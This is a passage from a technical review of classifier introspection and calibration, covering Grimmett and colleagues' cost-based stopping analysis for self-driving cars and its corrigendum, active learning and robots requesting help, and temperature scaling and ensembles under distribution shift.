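They then counted only the decisions with a normalised entropy below a threshold, which they raised step by step. The SVMs and LogitBoost made many of their mistakes at low entropy, while the GPCs and the IVM made most of theirs at high entropy. Grimmett and colleagues had already seen this pattern in 2013 with five traffic-light detectors. In both papers the GPCs were also less confident in their correct decisions. The forest was uncertain about nearly everything.

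These tests check whether a classifier is uncertain when it is wrong. They provide little evidence about the effect of distance from the training data, because the training and test windows came from the same collections and the group did not measure how far each missed object lay from the training examples.

### When the car should stop

A car that stops for nothing wastes a little time, and a car that fails to stop for a pedestrian may kill someone. Suppose a needless stop costs 1, a missed object costs R, and correct decisions cost nothing. If the probability of an object is p, driving on costs Rp on average and stopping costs 1 − p. The car should drive on only if Rp is less than 1 − p, which means

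p < 1 / (1 + R)

The threshold is 0.5 when R = 1, 0.25 when R = 3, 0.01 when R = 99, and about one in ten million when R = 10⁷, the highest ratio in the experiment. R is below 1 when a needless stop is the worse error. Grimmett and colleagues point out that this is the case for an automatic emergency brake, which only backs up a human driver. If a needless stop is ten times worse, R is 0.1 and the brake should act only when p is above 0.91.

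The group recommend that engineers set the costs and use the rule to calculate the threshold, since people can usually judge costs more easily than probabilities. This is sound advice if the classifier's probabilities are accurate near the threshold.

Always stopping provides a benchmark for checking a classifier's probabilities. A car that always stops never hits anything, and on the traffic-light test it receives a penalty of 1 for each of the 2,500 background windows. A classifier that is calibrated on the test inputs cannot do worse than this on average, because the rule drives on only where driving on has the lower expected penalty. If a classifier's total penalty is far above 2,500, its low probabilities are too low.

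At R = 10⁷, even one missed light is strong evidence of this. The car drives on only where p is below one in ten million, so if the probabilities were calibrated, the chance of missing any light in 3,500 windows would be under 0.04%. A single miss would cost ten million, 4,000 times as much as stopping at every window.

The absence of a miss is much weaker evidence. A classifier that confidently misses one traffic light in a thousand has a 37% chance of missing none in a test of 1,000 lights, yet at R = 10⁷ its average cost would be 10,000 per light. When R is this large, a single mislabelled test image could also decide the ranking.

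Probabilities this small are unlikely to be accurate for any of the seven classifiers. Checking a stated probability of one in ten million by counting takes tens of millions of windows, and these classifiers learned from 700 or 750. Their smallest probabilities therefore depend mostly on the formula that turns scores into probabilities, which is applied far beyond the data used to set its parameters.

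### The original result

The group raised R from 1 to 10⁷ and added up the cost of each classifier's decisions on the three datasets. They also counted correct decisions, because a car that never moves avoids every collision.

In the paper's opening chart, the linear SVM made 44 catastrophic decisions, the RBF SVM 17 and LogitBoost 10. The random forest, the IVM and both GPCs made none. The SVMs' total costs rose steeply with R. Grimmett and colleagues concluded that classifiers that average over models make better decisions than those that use a single model, and will cause fewer catastrophic accidents even when their precision and recall look slightly worse.

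The random forest missed the most pedestrians at the usual threshold of 0.5, but its probabilities for them were rarely far below 0.5, so a moderately high R was enough to make the car stop for them.

The forest's record at the highest values of R is less informative. With 500 trees voting, the smallest nonzero probability it can give is 0.002. Once R passes 499, the car drives on only if no tree votes for an object, so raising R further changes nothing. If all 500 trees had missed a pedestrian, the car would have driven on at any value of R.

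### The blind spot

After publication, the group found that their SVMs never returned a probability between 0.0025 and some value below one in a million. They traced this gap, which they call a blind spot, to limits they had set on the optimisation that fits the SVMs' probability curve. Some probabilities that should have fallen in the gap came out below it.

The rule's threshold enters the gap at R = 399 and leaves it only when R exceeds a million. Over this range, the SVMs' decisions could not change, however heavily a miss was penalized. This produced the flat stretches in the original graphs, where the SVMs' number of correct decisions stayed constant as R rose.

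Suppose an SVM should have given a particular traffic light a probability of 0.001. The car would then stop only if R was above 999. If the fault lowered the probability to 10⁻⁷, the car would stop only if R was above about ten million. At R = 100,000, the fault alone would turn a correct stop into a miss that costs 100,000.

In a corrigendum, which now follows the paper in the same document, Grimmett and colleagues removed the gap and repeated the experiment with ten independent runs per dataset. The SVMs improved, especially the RBF SVM, but they did not become safe:

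- On traffic lights, the linear SVM still cost more than every classifier except LogitBoost.
- On pedestrians, both SVMs still made bad decisions, though less catastrophic ones than before.
- On cars, the linear SVM's bad decisions remained, and the linear GPC now made catastrophic ones too.

The linear GPC's failures were found because the group included more runs. The blind spot affected only SVMs, so it played no part in them. The linear GPC's lack of failures in the original paper was at least partly luck, which is to be expected when a few rare events decide the result.

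The linear GPC's failures also count against the idea that averaging over models prevents such errors. A GPC's probability, Φ(μ / √(1 + σ²)), falls below one in ten million when the mean score μ is below −5.2√(1 + σ²). Averaging adds the variance σ² under the root, which makes such extreme probabilities rarer but still possible.

### What the group now conclude

The group still hold that the GPCs are slightly more introspective than the SVMs, because the SVMs are overconfident, but they no longer claim that this improves decisions. They write that no classifier consistently avoided catastrophic outcomes on all three datasets, and that the differences in introspection "do not seem to make a tangible difference in decision making".

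The random forest doesn't fit this conclusion well. The group also write that it avoided high-cost errors, but only by being uncertain about all decisions. Presumably they don't count this as success, and they are right in the case of a car, which has to reach its destination.

The corrected result does not show that introspection is useless for decisions either. The group name two influences they did not control, the choice of kernel and the calibration of each classifier's probabilities. Both could matter more than averaging. All three classifiers that the corrigendum calls linear (apparently the linear SVM, the linear GPC and, oddly, LogitBoost) made catastrophic decisions on at least one dataset. The RBF SVM, which uses a single model, improved markedly once its calibration was repaired.

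Readers can easily miss the change. The paper's entry in the Oxford Robotics Institute's *MRG Publications* mentions the corrigendum, but the abstract still describes results showing that better introspection improves decision-making.

### Two invented classifiers

No real classifier behaved as Grimmett and colleagues hoped, so they invented two to show what introspection could achieve. Both are wrong on 25% of inputs. The "uniform" classifier is wrong that often whatever probability it gives, while the "optimal" classifier is wrong only when its probability is near 0.5.

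The corrigendum shows the two classifiers' behaviour as curves, without formulas. The calculations below assume the simplest curves that fit the description, which spread both classifiers' probabilities evenly between 0 and 1. The optimal classifier is then always right when its probability is below 0.25 or above 0.75, and right half the time in between. The normalised entropy at 0.25 is 0.81, which agrees with the threshold of 0.8 that the group mention when they compare this classifier with the real ones.

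Neither classifier is calibrated. On a test set with equal numbers of objects and background windows, their accuracy compares with their confidence as follows.

| Confidence | Average confidence | Accuracy of "uniform" | Accuracy of "optimal" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.625 | 75% | 50% |
| 0.75 to 1 | 0.875 | 75% | 100% |

The uniform classifier is underconfident in the lower half of its range and overconfident in the upper half. The optimal classifier is instead overconfident when it is guessing and underconfident when it is certain to be right. Every gap in the table is 12.5 points, so both have an ECE of 12.5 points. Both also have an average confidence of 0.75, which equals their accuracy. Neither ECE nor average confidence distinguishes the two classifiers, although the group places them at opposite ends of the introspective scale.

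The cost rule does distinguish them. The group simulated 2,000 objects and 5,000 background windows, for which always stopping costs 5,000. At R = 1 both classifiers have an expected cost of 1,750. The next table gives the expected costs at higher ratios. Its last two columns give the costs after correcting the probabilities by replacing each with the true share of objects among the inputs that receive it.

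| R | "Uniform" | "Optimal" | "Uniform", corrected | "Optimal", corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5,227 | 4,091 | 5,000 | 2,500 |
| 1,000 | 5,992 | 4,990 | 5,000 | 2,500 |
| 10,000,000 | 6,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 2,500 |

The group correctly claim that the optimal classifier never costs more than the uniform one, but without the correction it is hardly better than always stopping once R is large. When it gives a class a probability below 0.25, that class is never the correct one. Yet most of these probabilities are values such as 0.1 or 0.02 rather than zero, and at R = 1,000 the car has to stop for both. The correction sets them to zero, so the car drives on for half of the background windows at any R, and the cost falls to 2,500.

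Correcting the uniform classifier reduces the loss much less. Its low probabilities don't indicate which inputs are safe, so at these cost ratios the corrected version always stops. Good decisions therefore need confidence that separates right answers from wrong ones, which the optimal classifier has, and confidence values on the scale the decision rule requires, which it lacks.

When decisions involve extreme costs, the uniform classifier also does surprisingly well compared with the worst real classifiers, which incurred far higher costs even though the uniform one was invented to have no introspection at all. Its expected cost never exceeds 6,000, because it spreads its errors evenly and very few fall in the extreme tail. At R = 1,000, it misses about one object per run. The corrigendum's cost scales for the real classifiers on traffic lights and cars reach a million.

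### Counting errors near the middle

The original paper and the corrigendum also use a measure that doesn't involve costs, the share of a classifier's errors that fall inside a window around a probability of 0.5. A window with a half-width of 0.1, for example, covers probabilities from 0.4 to 0.6. Widening the window from nothing to the full range gives a curve that rises from 0 to 100%. The curve rises early if the classifier makes its errors with high uncertainty.

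The uniform classifier's curve is a straight line, reaching 20% of its errors at a half-width of 0.1 and 50% at 0.25. The optimal classifier's curve is twice as steep, reaching 40% at 0.1 and 100% at 0.25.

Grimmett and colleagues plotted the curves for the real classifiers using 1,000 objects and 1,000 background windows per dataset. On all three datasets, the GPCs, the IVM and the random forest gave probabilities nearer to 0.5 when they were wrong than the SVMs and LogitBoost did. They judge the SVMs and LogitBoost overconfident even compared with the uniform classifier. This part of the evidence for averaging still holds after the correction, because the blind spot changed only probabilities that were already close to zero.

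The random forest does very well on this measure, but the curve counts only errors. A classifier that gave every input a probability between 0.4 and 0.6 would have all its errors within 0.1 of 0.5, compared with 40% for the optimal classifier, but all its correct answers would fall in that range too. The forest comes close to this. Its curve doesn't show whether its confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, so the group call the curve one side of "the introspective coin" and the confidence of correct decisions the other.

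The measure also penalizes both kinds of error equally. Stopping needlessly because the classifier gave a 0.99 probability of a pedestrian counts as much as missing a pedestrian because it gave 0.01, even if the car's designers consider the miss a thousand times worse.

The curves barely distinguish between extreme probabilities, which may explain how the GPCs could have better curves than the SVMs without making reliably better decisions. Suppose a classifier misses two pedestrians, giving the first a probability of 0.002 and the second 10⁻⁷. These probabilities are 0.498 and 0.4999999 away from 0.5, so they fall at practically the same point on the curve. But at R = 10,000, the car stops for the first pedestrian and hits the second.

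## A robot that asks a person about the inputs it is unsure of

A classifier's confidence can be used to decide which images a person should label, as well as when to stop a car. In *Driven Learning for Driving*, Triebel, Grimmett and colleagues built a system that does this for maps of traffic lights. Self-driving cars of the time relied on maps showing every light on a route, and people usually made these maps by hand. The Oxford system finds the lights in film of the route, asks a person about the images it is least sure of, and retrains on the answers. This procedure is called active learning.

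### The loop

The classifier is the informative vector machine (IVM), the cheaper version of the GPC from the road-sign experiment. Each round has five steps:

1. Train the IVM on all the labelled image windows collected so far.
2. Apply it to the next 1,000 windows and compute the normalised entropy of each prediction.
3. Keep the windows with an entropy above 0.97 and sort them from most to least uncertain.
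4. Ask a person to label the top 50, or all of them if there are fewer than 50.
5. Add the answers to the training data. If the set has outgrown a chosen limit, discard the examples that reduced the IVM's entropy least in the last round of training.

With two classes, an entropy of 0.97 corresponds to a probability of about 0.6. The system therefore asks about a window only when it puts the probability that the window shows a traffic light between 0.4 and 0.6.

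A robot with an overconfident classifier would never ask about the classifier's worst mistakes. Suppose a window contains a traffic light of an unfamiliar shape, and the classifier gives a probability of 0.001 that it is a traffic light. The entropy is only 0.01, so the robot doesn't ask a person about the window, and the mistake can persist through every round of retraining. The robot asks instead about windows near the boundary between the classes, often in regions where the classifier already has plenty of examples.

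A robot that uses the RBF SVM is especially at risk of not asking about inputs far from the training data, because the SVM gives them all the same fixed probability. If that probability happens to be 0.3, the robot will ask about none of them. The IVM's probability returns to 0.5 for these inputs, so the robot asks about them first. Its questions can still be poor, because entropy is also high for ambiguous windows, and a person's label for one blurred window does little to help classify the next.

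### The comparison with an SVM

The group compared the IVM with a calibrated RBF SVM on the Paris traffic-light film. They drew the initial training data from the first 5,800 of its 11,179 frames and the test windows from the rest.

One experiment tested whether the IVM's questions also helped other classifiers. An IVM and an SVM were trained on the same 200 traffic lights and 200 background windows, and each then chose up to 50 of 1,000 new windows for labelling. The group trained a new IVM and a new SVM on each of the two enlarged sets and tested all four on another 1,000 windows. Over 100 repetitions, both kinds of classifier had higher precision and recall with the IVM's choices, and the difference was statistically significant but small. The group's chart covers only 0.95 to 1, so the gains were at most a few percentage points.

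A second experiment tested the full loop, starting from 50 traffic lights and 500 background windows. The IVM began with a lower F1 score than the SVM, overtook it by the second round of questions, and stayed ahead. Most of its improvement came in the first three rounds. Both classifiers learned faster from their most uncertain windows than from windows chosen at random.

The blind spot in the 2016 paper's SVMs cannot explain this result, because it affected only probabilities near zero, where the robot asks no questions with either classifier.

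A more serious concern is that some of the IVM's advantage could come from asking more questions than the SVM. The group don't report how many the SVM asked. The IVM's training set grew from 550 to at most 650 examples in ten rounds, so it asked no more than about 100 questions, although the limit allowed 500. The entropy threshold evidently kept the number down, and it may have held the SVM to a different number.

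The test frames also amount to less than four minutes of film at 25 frames a second. The same lights must have appeared in many rounds, so a label from one round could help classify a nearly identical window in the next. This makes the learning curves weak evidence about unfamiliar streets, though it is not a problem if the aim is to map the filmed street.

To see what the IVM asked about, the group looked at the 27 most certain and 27 least certain windows at three stages. Before any questions, the most certain were all background, mostly even surfaces such as tarmac, and the least certain were all traffic lights. This makes sense for a classifier trained on ten times as many background windows as lights. After three rounds of questions, it was very confident about lights that had been uncertain at first. After ten rounds, the uncertain windows were a more even mix of lights and background.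 The most certain classifications were correct at every stage.

### Sparsity, timing and forgetting

In these experiments the IVM kept only 20% of its training examples in the active set, or 110 of 550. The group tested this setting separately on 11,000 windows. About 6,000 correct answers but fewer than ten wrong ones had an entropy below 0.5. As in the 2016 paper, larger active sets made the IVM more confident, but this changed little above 60%, where the IVM behaved much like the full GPC. A small active set saves computation, but it leaves the IVM less certain, so it probably also puts more windows above the threshold and takes more of the person's time.

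Each round of training took about 1.5 seconds for the IVM and ten minutes for the SVM, or about 17 seconds and nearly two hours over eleven rounds. Most of the difference comes from choosing the settings. For the SVM, the group tried 144 combinations and trained each ten times on different parts of the data, for a total of 1,440 runs of about 0.4 seconds each. The IVM adjusts its kernel during ordinary training.

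Discarding old examples to keep the set at 550 did not lower the F1 score. But the IVM discarded at most about 100 examples in total, which is a limited test for a robot meant to run for years. The method also judges each example separately. If two examples are nearly identical, each looks dispensable because the other is there, and the system may discard both. The group acknowledge this and expect the result to depend on the dataset.

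### Predicting failure from past failures

Another approach predicts a classifier's failures from its past mistakes rather than from its own confidence. In *Learn from experience*, Gurău, Rao and colleagues (2017) predicted where a car's pedestrian detector would fail, so that the car could hand control to a person in time. They drove the same route through Milton Keynes, England, eight times over six months, covering 60 km. To avoid labelling 70,000 images by hand, they treated the output of a laser-based detector as correct.

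The record for each place contains the number of correct detections, k, out of n observations (false alarms and missed pedestrians both count as errors). Before the first visit, every success rate θ between 0 and 1 is equally plausible. After n observations, θ has the distribution Beta(1 + k, 1 + n − k). The detector counts as failing if θ is below a chosen standard τ, and the car compares the expected loss from driving itself with the expected loss from handing over.

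Suppose that τ is 0.6 and the two kinds of mistake are equally bad. After 8 correct detections out of 10, the probability that θ is below 0.6 is 12%, so the car drives itself. At a place it has never visited, the probability is 60%, so it hands over control. But if the designers lower τ to 0.4, the probability at the new place is 40%, and the car drives itself even though it has no information about the place.

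Gurău and colleagues tested two versions. One used all past observations near the car's position, and the other used only those from images that also looked similar to the current one. The table gives their results for an SVM detector and a neural network, with τ = 0.6 and equal costs. The last column is the third column divided by the second.

| Detector and record | Frames driven autonomously | Driven despite an error | Handed over needlessly | Share of driven frames with an error |
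|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM, place only | 6.6% | 1.4% | 51.4% | 21% |
| SVM, place and appearance | 41.3% | 12.4% | 27.7% | 30% |
| Network, place only | 16.6% | 6.9% | 39.7% | 41% |
| Network, place and appearance | 32.7% | 14.1% | 30.7% | 43% |

These figures imply that the SVM made at least one error on about 43% of all frames and the network on about 51%. The records therefore helped the car choose safer frames, but the improvement for the network was modest. Some of the network's apparent errors may have been real pedestrians that the laser missed.

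The approach works with any detector, including one that is confidently wrong. One bike rack on the route always caused false alarms, and a record can reveal this however sure the detector is. The place-only version can also predict trouble before the journey starts. Early warning matters because drivers can need 15 seconds to take back control, according to research cited by Gurău and colleagues, and a car at 50 km/h travels about 200 metres in that time. Their own predictions were not yet steady enough to give drivers this much warning, and in one setting the decision changed every metre on average.

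They did not test the records against built-in uncertainty because they thought the two were hard to compare fairly. A classifier's uncertainty applies to one window, while a record applies to the whole image and is available before the detector runs. A record can therefore miss something unfamiliar in a familiar place. If the detector has done well at a crossing on ten visits, the record will still be good when a pedestrian in an unfamiliar costume steps out there on the eleventh.

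*Introspective Perception for Mobile Robots* (Rabiee and Biswas, 2023) replaces the record of places with a second neural network, which predicts the size of the perception system's errors from the raw sensor data. The robot can collect its own training examples by comparing its camera readings with those of a better sensor, which only a few robots in a fleet need to carry, or by comparing an early estimate with a later, more accurate one. The second network can be small, and running it takes less computation than averaging over many copies of a large one. Engineers have to update it whenever they retrain the perception system.

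But the second network is also learned, and Rabiee and Biswas acknowledge that it is prone to errors on inputs outside its own training distribution. They argue that robots which keep collecting data wherever they work will rarely meet such inputs. The new data helps from the second time a robot meets a kind of input, but an introspective classifier is supposed to be uncertain the first time.

Recent work has extended this approach to deciding when to ask for help. *INSIGHT* (2025) uses examples of moments when a robot arm performed poorly and should have asked for help. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) trains a robot to predict from past interactions whether a person's intervention would be useful.

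### Letting the robot label the easy cases

A robot can also save a person's time by using its confidence to decide which images need no human label. In *Introspective Robot Perception using Smoothed Predictions from Bayesian Neural Networks*, Feng, Durner and colleagues (2021) trained a network to recognise 51 kinds of household object. The network makes each prediction 50 times with different units randomly switched off, then averages the results to approximate averaging over many models.

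The group used the AUROC to measure how well the classifier's uncertainty separated new kinds of object from correctly recognised ones. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen new object receives a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen correctly recognised one, with 0.5 for chance. It rose from 0.664 for an ordinary network to 0.783, with almost no change in accuracy.

To adapt the network to a new set of images, the group let it label the images it was most confident about, while a person labelled a small random sample. Accuracy was 66.9% without adaptation and 91.7% after a person labelled 3% of the images. When a person labelled 1% and the network labelled 2%, accuracy was 89.6%, so a third of the human labelling gave nearly the same result. Overconfidence is more harmful in this arrangement than in the Oxford one, because the network trains on its confident mistakes as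 if they were correct.

### A robot arm that requests demonstrations

In 2026, Keller, Bloße and colleagues, in *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*, applied a Gaussian process to a much larger kind of model. Their robot policy is a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into the movements of a robot arm. They take the network's internal description of a situation, z, and compute how poorly the training demonstrations Z cover it:

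u(z) = k(z, z) − k(z, Z) (K + λI)⁻¹ k(Z, z)

k is the squared exponential kernel, K holds the similarities between the training demonstrations, and λ is a small constant. With one demonstration and λ close to zero, u is 0 at the demonstration, 0.63 at a distance of one kernel length, and almost 1 at three. Unlike the entropy in the Oxford system, u depends only on the inputs, so it stays low in an ambiguous situation that the demonstrations cover well.

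Keller and colleagues tested the method in simulation on ten household tasks, three of which the policy had already trained on. The system requested five demonstrations in each of 15 rounds. The policy's success rate reached 65.7% when the system used u to choose its requests and 54.7% when it chose them at random. Two methods that measure disagreement between a pair of separately trained policies reached 61.9% and 64.4%, but needed about 44 minutes of extra computation per round, versus one minute for u. Part of the gain over random requests came from avoiding repetition. All 75 demonstrations requested with u were new, compared with about 46 of those requested at random.

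They also used u to decide which situations to pass to a stronger policy, which stood in for a human helper. On a scale where 0 is random choice and 1 is the best choice in hindsight, u scored 0.50, while counting the demonstrations for each task scored 0.52. Within a single task, where the count does not help, u scored 0.05 after ten rounds of random requests. The distance measure had mostly identified the tasks with little training data. This is still useful, since no such count exists for a task the robot has never encountered.

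The score within tasks rose to 0.40 when, in a further experiment, the group altered the images and instructions and trained the stronger policy on the same kinds of alteration. Asking for help was most useful when the camera on the robot's wrist went black, because the stronger policy then succeeded half the time and the original never did. Slight noise in the images raised the measured unfamiliarity but didn't hurt performance, and moving the main camera hurt both policies about equally. When something hid most of the target object, the stronger policy did 9 percentage points worse than the policy that asked for help.

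## Calibrated image classifiers tested on corrupted and unfamiliar images

Most image classifiers are now deep neural networks, and temperature scaling is a common remedy for their overconfidence. It works very well on images like the training data. When Guo and colleagues applied it to a 110-layer network that sorts small photographs into 100 classes, the ECE fell from 16.5% to 1.3%. If the correction carried over to unfamiliar images, calibrating a classifier would also make it introspective. Since 2019, several groups have tested whether it does, using blurred photographs, sketches, scans from other hospitals and pictures of things absent from the training data.

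### Dividing the scores by one number

The last layer of a network produces a raw score for each class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits z₁, z₂ and so on into probabilities. Temperature scaling first divides every logit by the same number T, the temperature:

p(class k) = exp(z_k / T) / (exp(z₁ / T) + exp(z₂ / T) + …)

A temperature of T = 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. Higher temperatures bring them closer together, and they become equal as T approaches infinity. Temperatures below 1 spread them apart until, in the limit as T approaches 0, one class has all the probability.

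Engineers fit T after training, without changing the network. They choose the T that minimizes the average of −log p(correct class) on labelled images that the network did not train on. This penalty is very large when the correct class has a probability near zero, so confident mistakes push T up. Networks usually train on the same penalty, which helps explain their overconfidence. Guo and colleagues point out that a network that already classifies almost every training image correctly can still lower the penalty by becoming more confident.

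Suppose a network distinguishes two types of road sign. On each of 1,000 held-out signs, the logit of the class it picks is 4 higher than the logit of the other class, so its confidence is 1 / (1 + exp(−4)) = 0.98, but it is right on only 880 of them. Temperature scaling divides the logits by a constant T, chosen to minimize the penalty on these signs. The penalty is lowest when the confidence is 0.88, which requires a difference of about 2, so T is 2. The network is then shown an unfamiliar type of sign, for which the difference is 6. Temperature scaling lowers its confidence from 0.998 to 0.95, which is still higher than its scaled confidence of 0.88 on familiar signs.

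If a two-class classifier is more confident on a far input than on a near one, no temperature can reverse that order. Its confidence is 1 / (1 + exp(−difference / T)), where the difference is the larger logit minus the smaller one. For every positive T, confidence rises with the difference. The predicted class also stays the same, however many classes there are, because dividing all the logits by the same positive number leaves the largest one largest.

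With three or more classes, temperature scaling can change which of two images has the higher confidence. An image with logits 3, 0 and 0 has a confidence of 0.91, and one with logits 2, 0 and −10 has 0.88. At T = 2, the confidences become 0.69 and 0.73, because the first image has two plausible alternatives to the top class and the second has only one. But this change depends only on the logits, not on how far an image is from the training data.

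### Two kinds of unfamiliar image

*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two kinds of shift away from the training data. In the first, an image still shows one of the network's classes but looks different, like a cat in fog. The image has a correct answer, so we can measure the gap between confidence and accuracy using expected calibration error (ECE). Confidence should fall only as far as accuracy does.

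Other images show none of the network's classes, like a house number given to a network trained only on animals and vehicles. Every answer is wrong, as in the Oxford road-sign experiment. Accuracy is therefore zero and the ECE is just the average confidence, so it isn't a useful measure of calibration. With ten classes, it can't be below 0.1. The most we can ask is that the network be as uncertain as possible, and more uncertain than it is on familiar images.

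### Corrupted photographs

For the first kind of shift, Ovadia and colleagues corrupted the test images from two standard photograph collections, CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of small pictures, and ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. They used 16 types of corruption, such as blurring, at five strengths each, which made 80 corrupted versions of each test set.

They compared ordinary networks with several methods that adjust or replace the usual confidence. Temperature scaling adjusted confidence using a temperature fitted on uncorrupted images. Dropout averaged 128 predictions, each made with different units randomly switched off. Feng and colleagues later used this approach for household objects. A version that needed less computation switched off units only before the last layer. Deep ensembles averaged the predictions of ten separately trained networks. Stochastic variational inference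 (SVI) learned a range of plausible values for each weight instead of a single value.

The table gives the median and upper quartile of the ECE across the corrupted test sets, in percentage points.

| | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 12.7 | 28.8 | 10.2 | 16.4 |
| Temperature scaling | 4.9 | 18.0 | 7.2 | 12.9 |
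| Dropout | 3.4 | 17.4 | 4.3 | 10.9 |
| Last-layer dropout | 13.6 | 29.2 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| SVI | 6.4 | 18.7 | – | – |
| Deep ensemble | 3.7 | 11.0 | 3.2 | 5.3 |

Temperature scaling improved calibration on corrupted photographs, but much less than on clean ones. On a quarter of the corrupted CIFAR-10 sets, its calibration error exceeded 18 points. Calibration got worse for every method as the corruption grew stronger. Ensembles were the best calibrated on the hardest sets, although dropout had a slightly lower median error on CIFAR-10.

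Temperature scaling can also make calibration worse. The group trained networks to predict clicks on advertisements and simulated a shift by replacing some input values with random ones. The median ECE was 11.3 points with temperature scaling and 9.7 without it. Ensembles didn't improve the ECE either, at 10.0. They did do better on the Brier score, which measures the squared error of the probabilities.

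The ranking of the methods was mostly stable, except for SVI. It did best on shifted handwritten digits, but the group struggled to make it work on larger problems. Results on a small, easy dataset are therefore a poor guide to choosing a method.

### Why separately trained networks may disagree

A deep ensemble consists of several networks with the same design, trained on the same data from different random starting weights. For each image, it averages the networks' predicted probabilities. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016), Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell proposed using ensembles to estimate uncertainty. People already used them to improve accuracy.

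Training pushes every member of the ensemble towards the right answers on the training images, so the members tend to agree on similar images. On very different images, their answers depend partly on their random starting weights and can conflict. Averaging conflicting answers lowers the ensemble's confidence, even if each member assigns its own answer a high probability.

The Oxford group made the same argument for averaging in Gaussian processes, but with infinitely many models instead of a handful. The benefit depends on how much the models differ. Gillis and Trappenberg attribute the strength of deep ensembles to separate training runs, which can arrive at quite different solutions. Dropout only produces variations on one trained network.

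An ensemble of ten has ten times as many weights as a single network, which might have explained its advantage. To check this, Ovadia and colleagues doubled the number of filters (the units that detect patterns) in single networks. The larger networks were no better calibrated on moderately or strongly corrupted images. The researchers also found that an ensemble of five networks gave most of the benefit.

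The members of an ensemble won't necessarily disagree on an unfamiliar image, because they share a design and training data and can make the same mistakes. If every member recognises "lorries prohibited" mainly by its red ring, they will all confidently give a 70 km/h sign that label. An ensemble also has no kernel to bring its prediction back to an even split between classes as inputs get farther from the training data.

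### Images and texts of no known class

Ovadia and colleagues also tested their CIFAR-10 networks on unfamiliar images, using photographs of house numbers. Temperature scaling gave the highest entropy of all the methods on these photographs. However, a temperature above 1 also raises the entropy on familiar images, and detecting unfamiliar images depends on the difference between the two. With networks trained on handwritten digits, most methods gave highly confident predictions on images that showed no digits.

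A test with text shows that results depend on which unknown classes are used. The researchers trained networks to sort messages from ten internet discussion groups, then gave them messages from ten other groups and sentences from an unrelated collection. Most methods were most uncertain about the unrelated sentences, but only ensembles were consistently more uncertain about messages from the other groups than about familiar messages. The paper calls the messages from the other groups "shifted", but none of them belongs to a known class, so they are more like images of an unfamiliar object than corrupted images of a familiar one.

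The hardest test used DNA sequences. The networks were trained on ten classes of bacteria, then tested on a mixture of these and 60 classes absent from the training data. Even with the best method, fewer than 65% of the answers given with at least 0.9 confidence were correct, when at least 90% should have been. The share of correct answers depends on the proportion of unfamiliar bacteria in the mixture.

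### Do newer and larger networks close the gap?

The networks in the 2019 study are now old, and *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer et al., 2021) reported more hopeful results. It found that the calibration of larger models held up better under distribution shift, and that some newer designs did especially well, including the Vision Transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches.

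Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found a different pattern in three later networks, ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA, which were underconfident on familiar ImageNet photographs. ConvNeXt was right 86.2% of the time with an ECE of 9.4 points, compared with 81.8% and 3.8 points for an older Vision Transformer. As corruption increased, the newer networks' ECE fell while the older ones' rose. On ImageNet-V2, a newly collected test set, ECE fell by 2.2 to 3.7 points for the newer networks and rose by 1.6 to 5.1 points for the older ones.

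The smaller gap between confidence and accuracy on corrupted images comes partly from two errors cancelling, though it looks like introspection. Suppose a network has an accuracy of 0.86 and an average confidence of 0.77 on familiar images, and these fall to 0.70 and 0.68 on corrupted images. The gap shrinks from 9 points to 2, but only because the network was underconfident on familiar images and its confidence then fell by 9 points while its accuracy fell by 16.

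Temperature scaling removes this initial underconfidence. For an underconfident network the fitted temperature is below 1, which raises confidence on every image. Hekler and colleagues found that it reduced ConvNeXt's ECE on familiar images from 9.4 points to 1.6, so an engineer who tested only on familiar images would have chosen to use it. But at the two strongest levels of corruption, it made EVA's ECE 1.8 and 3.4 points worse than it was without scaling.

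The advantage of the newer networks also depended on the kind of image. When Hekler and colleagues adapted ConvNeXt and BEiT to photographs of skin lesions and corrupted the test images, the networks' ECE rose along with their errors, as it had for older networks. They attribute the robustness on ImageNet to training methods, particularly pretraining on vast amounts of similar data. This can't be the whole explanation, because the older Vision Transformer was also pretrained on a very large version of ImageNet. They did not separate the effects of design, data and training method.

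The best evidence about pretraining comes from Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* They trained 420 networks on eight tasks and tested them on real changes, such as a different mammography scanner, hospital or country. Networks that started from a large pretrained model were better calibrated under shift than networks trained from scratch, whichever correction they applied. To separate pretraining from size, they compared a pretrained network with one of the same size and design trained from scratch, and the pretrained one did better. Among networks trained from scratch, larger ones tended to be worse calibrated.

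Pretraining narrows the gap, but size alone does not, and large errors remain when the images change enough. In *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026), uncorrected ImageNet classifiers had ECEs above 55 points on sketches of the same objects. The two 2025 studies also don't show how pretrained networks behave on images outside the known classes, because all their test images belonged to known classes.

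Tests of language models give a similar result, although "unfamiliar" is harder to define for a model trained on a vast range of text. Researchers usually mean questions unlike those used to fine-tune or calibrate the model. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) reports that Mistral-7B was overconfident on such questions and that temperature scaling only partly corrected this. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) used different groups of languages for the calibration and test questions. Confidence taken from the models' word probabilities had an average ECE of 14 points, compared with 8 for the paper's own method. *CALIBER* (2026) describes a training method that improved calibration on maths problems for models of two sizes. The improvement partly carried over to general questions, but the paper concludes that calibration there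 "remains challenging".

Difficulty may explain part of this overconfidence. Moore (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found that commercial language models were most overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on easy ones. This would happen if confidence varied less than accuracy from one test to another. Corrupted photographs are harder to classify than clean ones, so a network could be overconfident on them for the same reason, regardless of how far they are from the training data.

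### Corrections that allow for unfamiliar inputs

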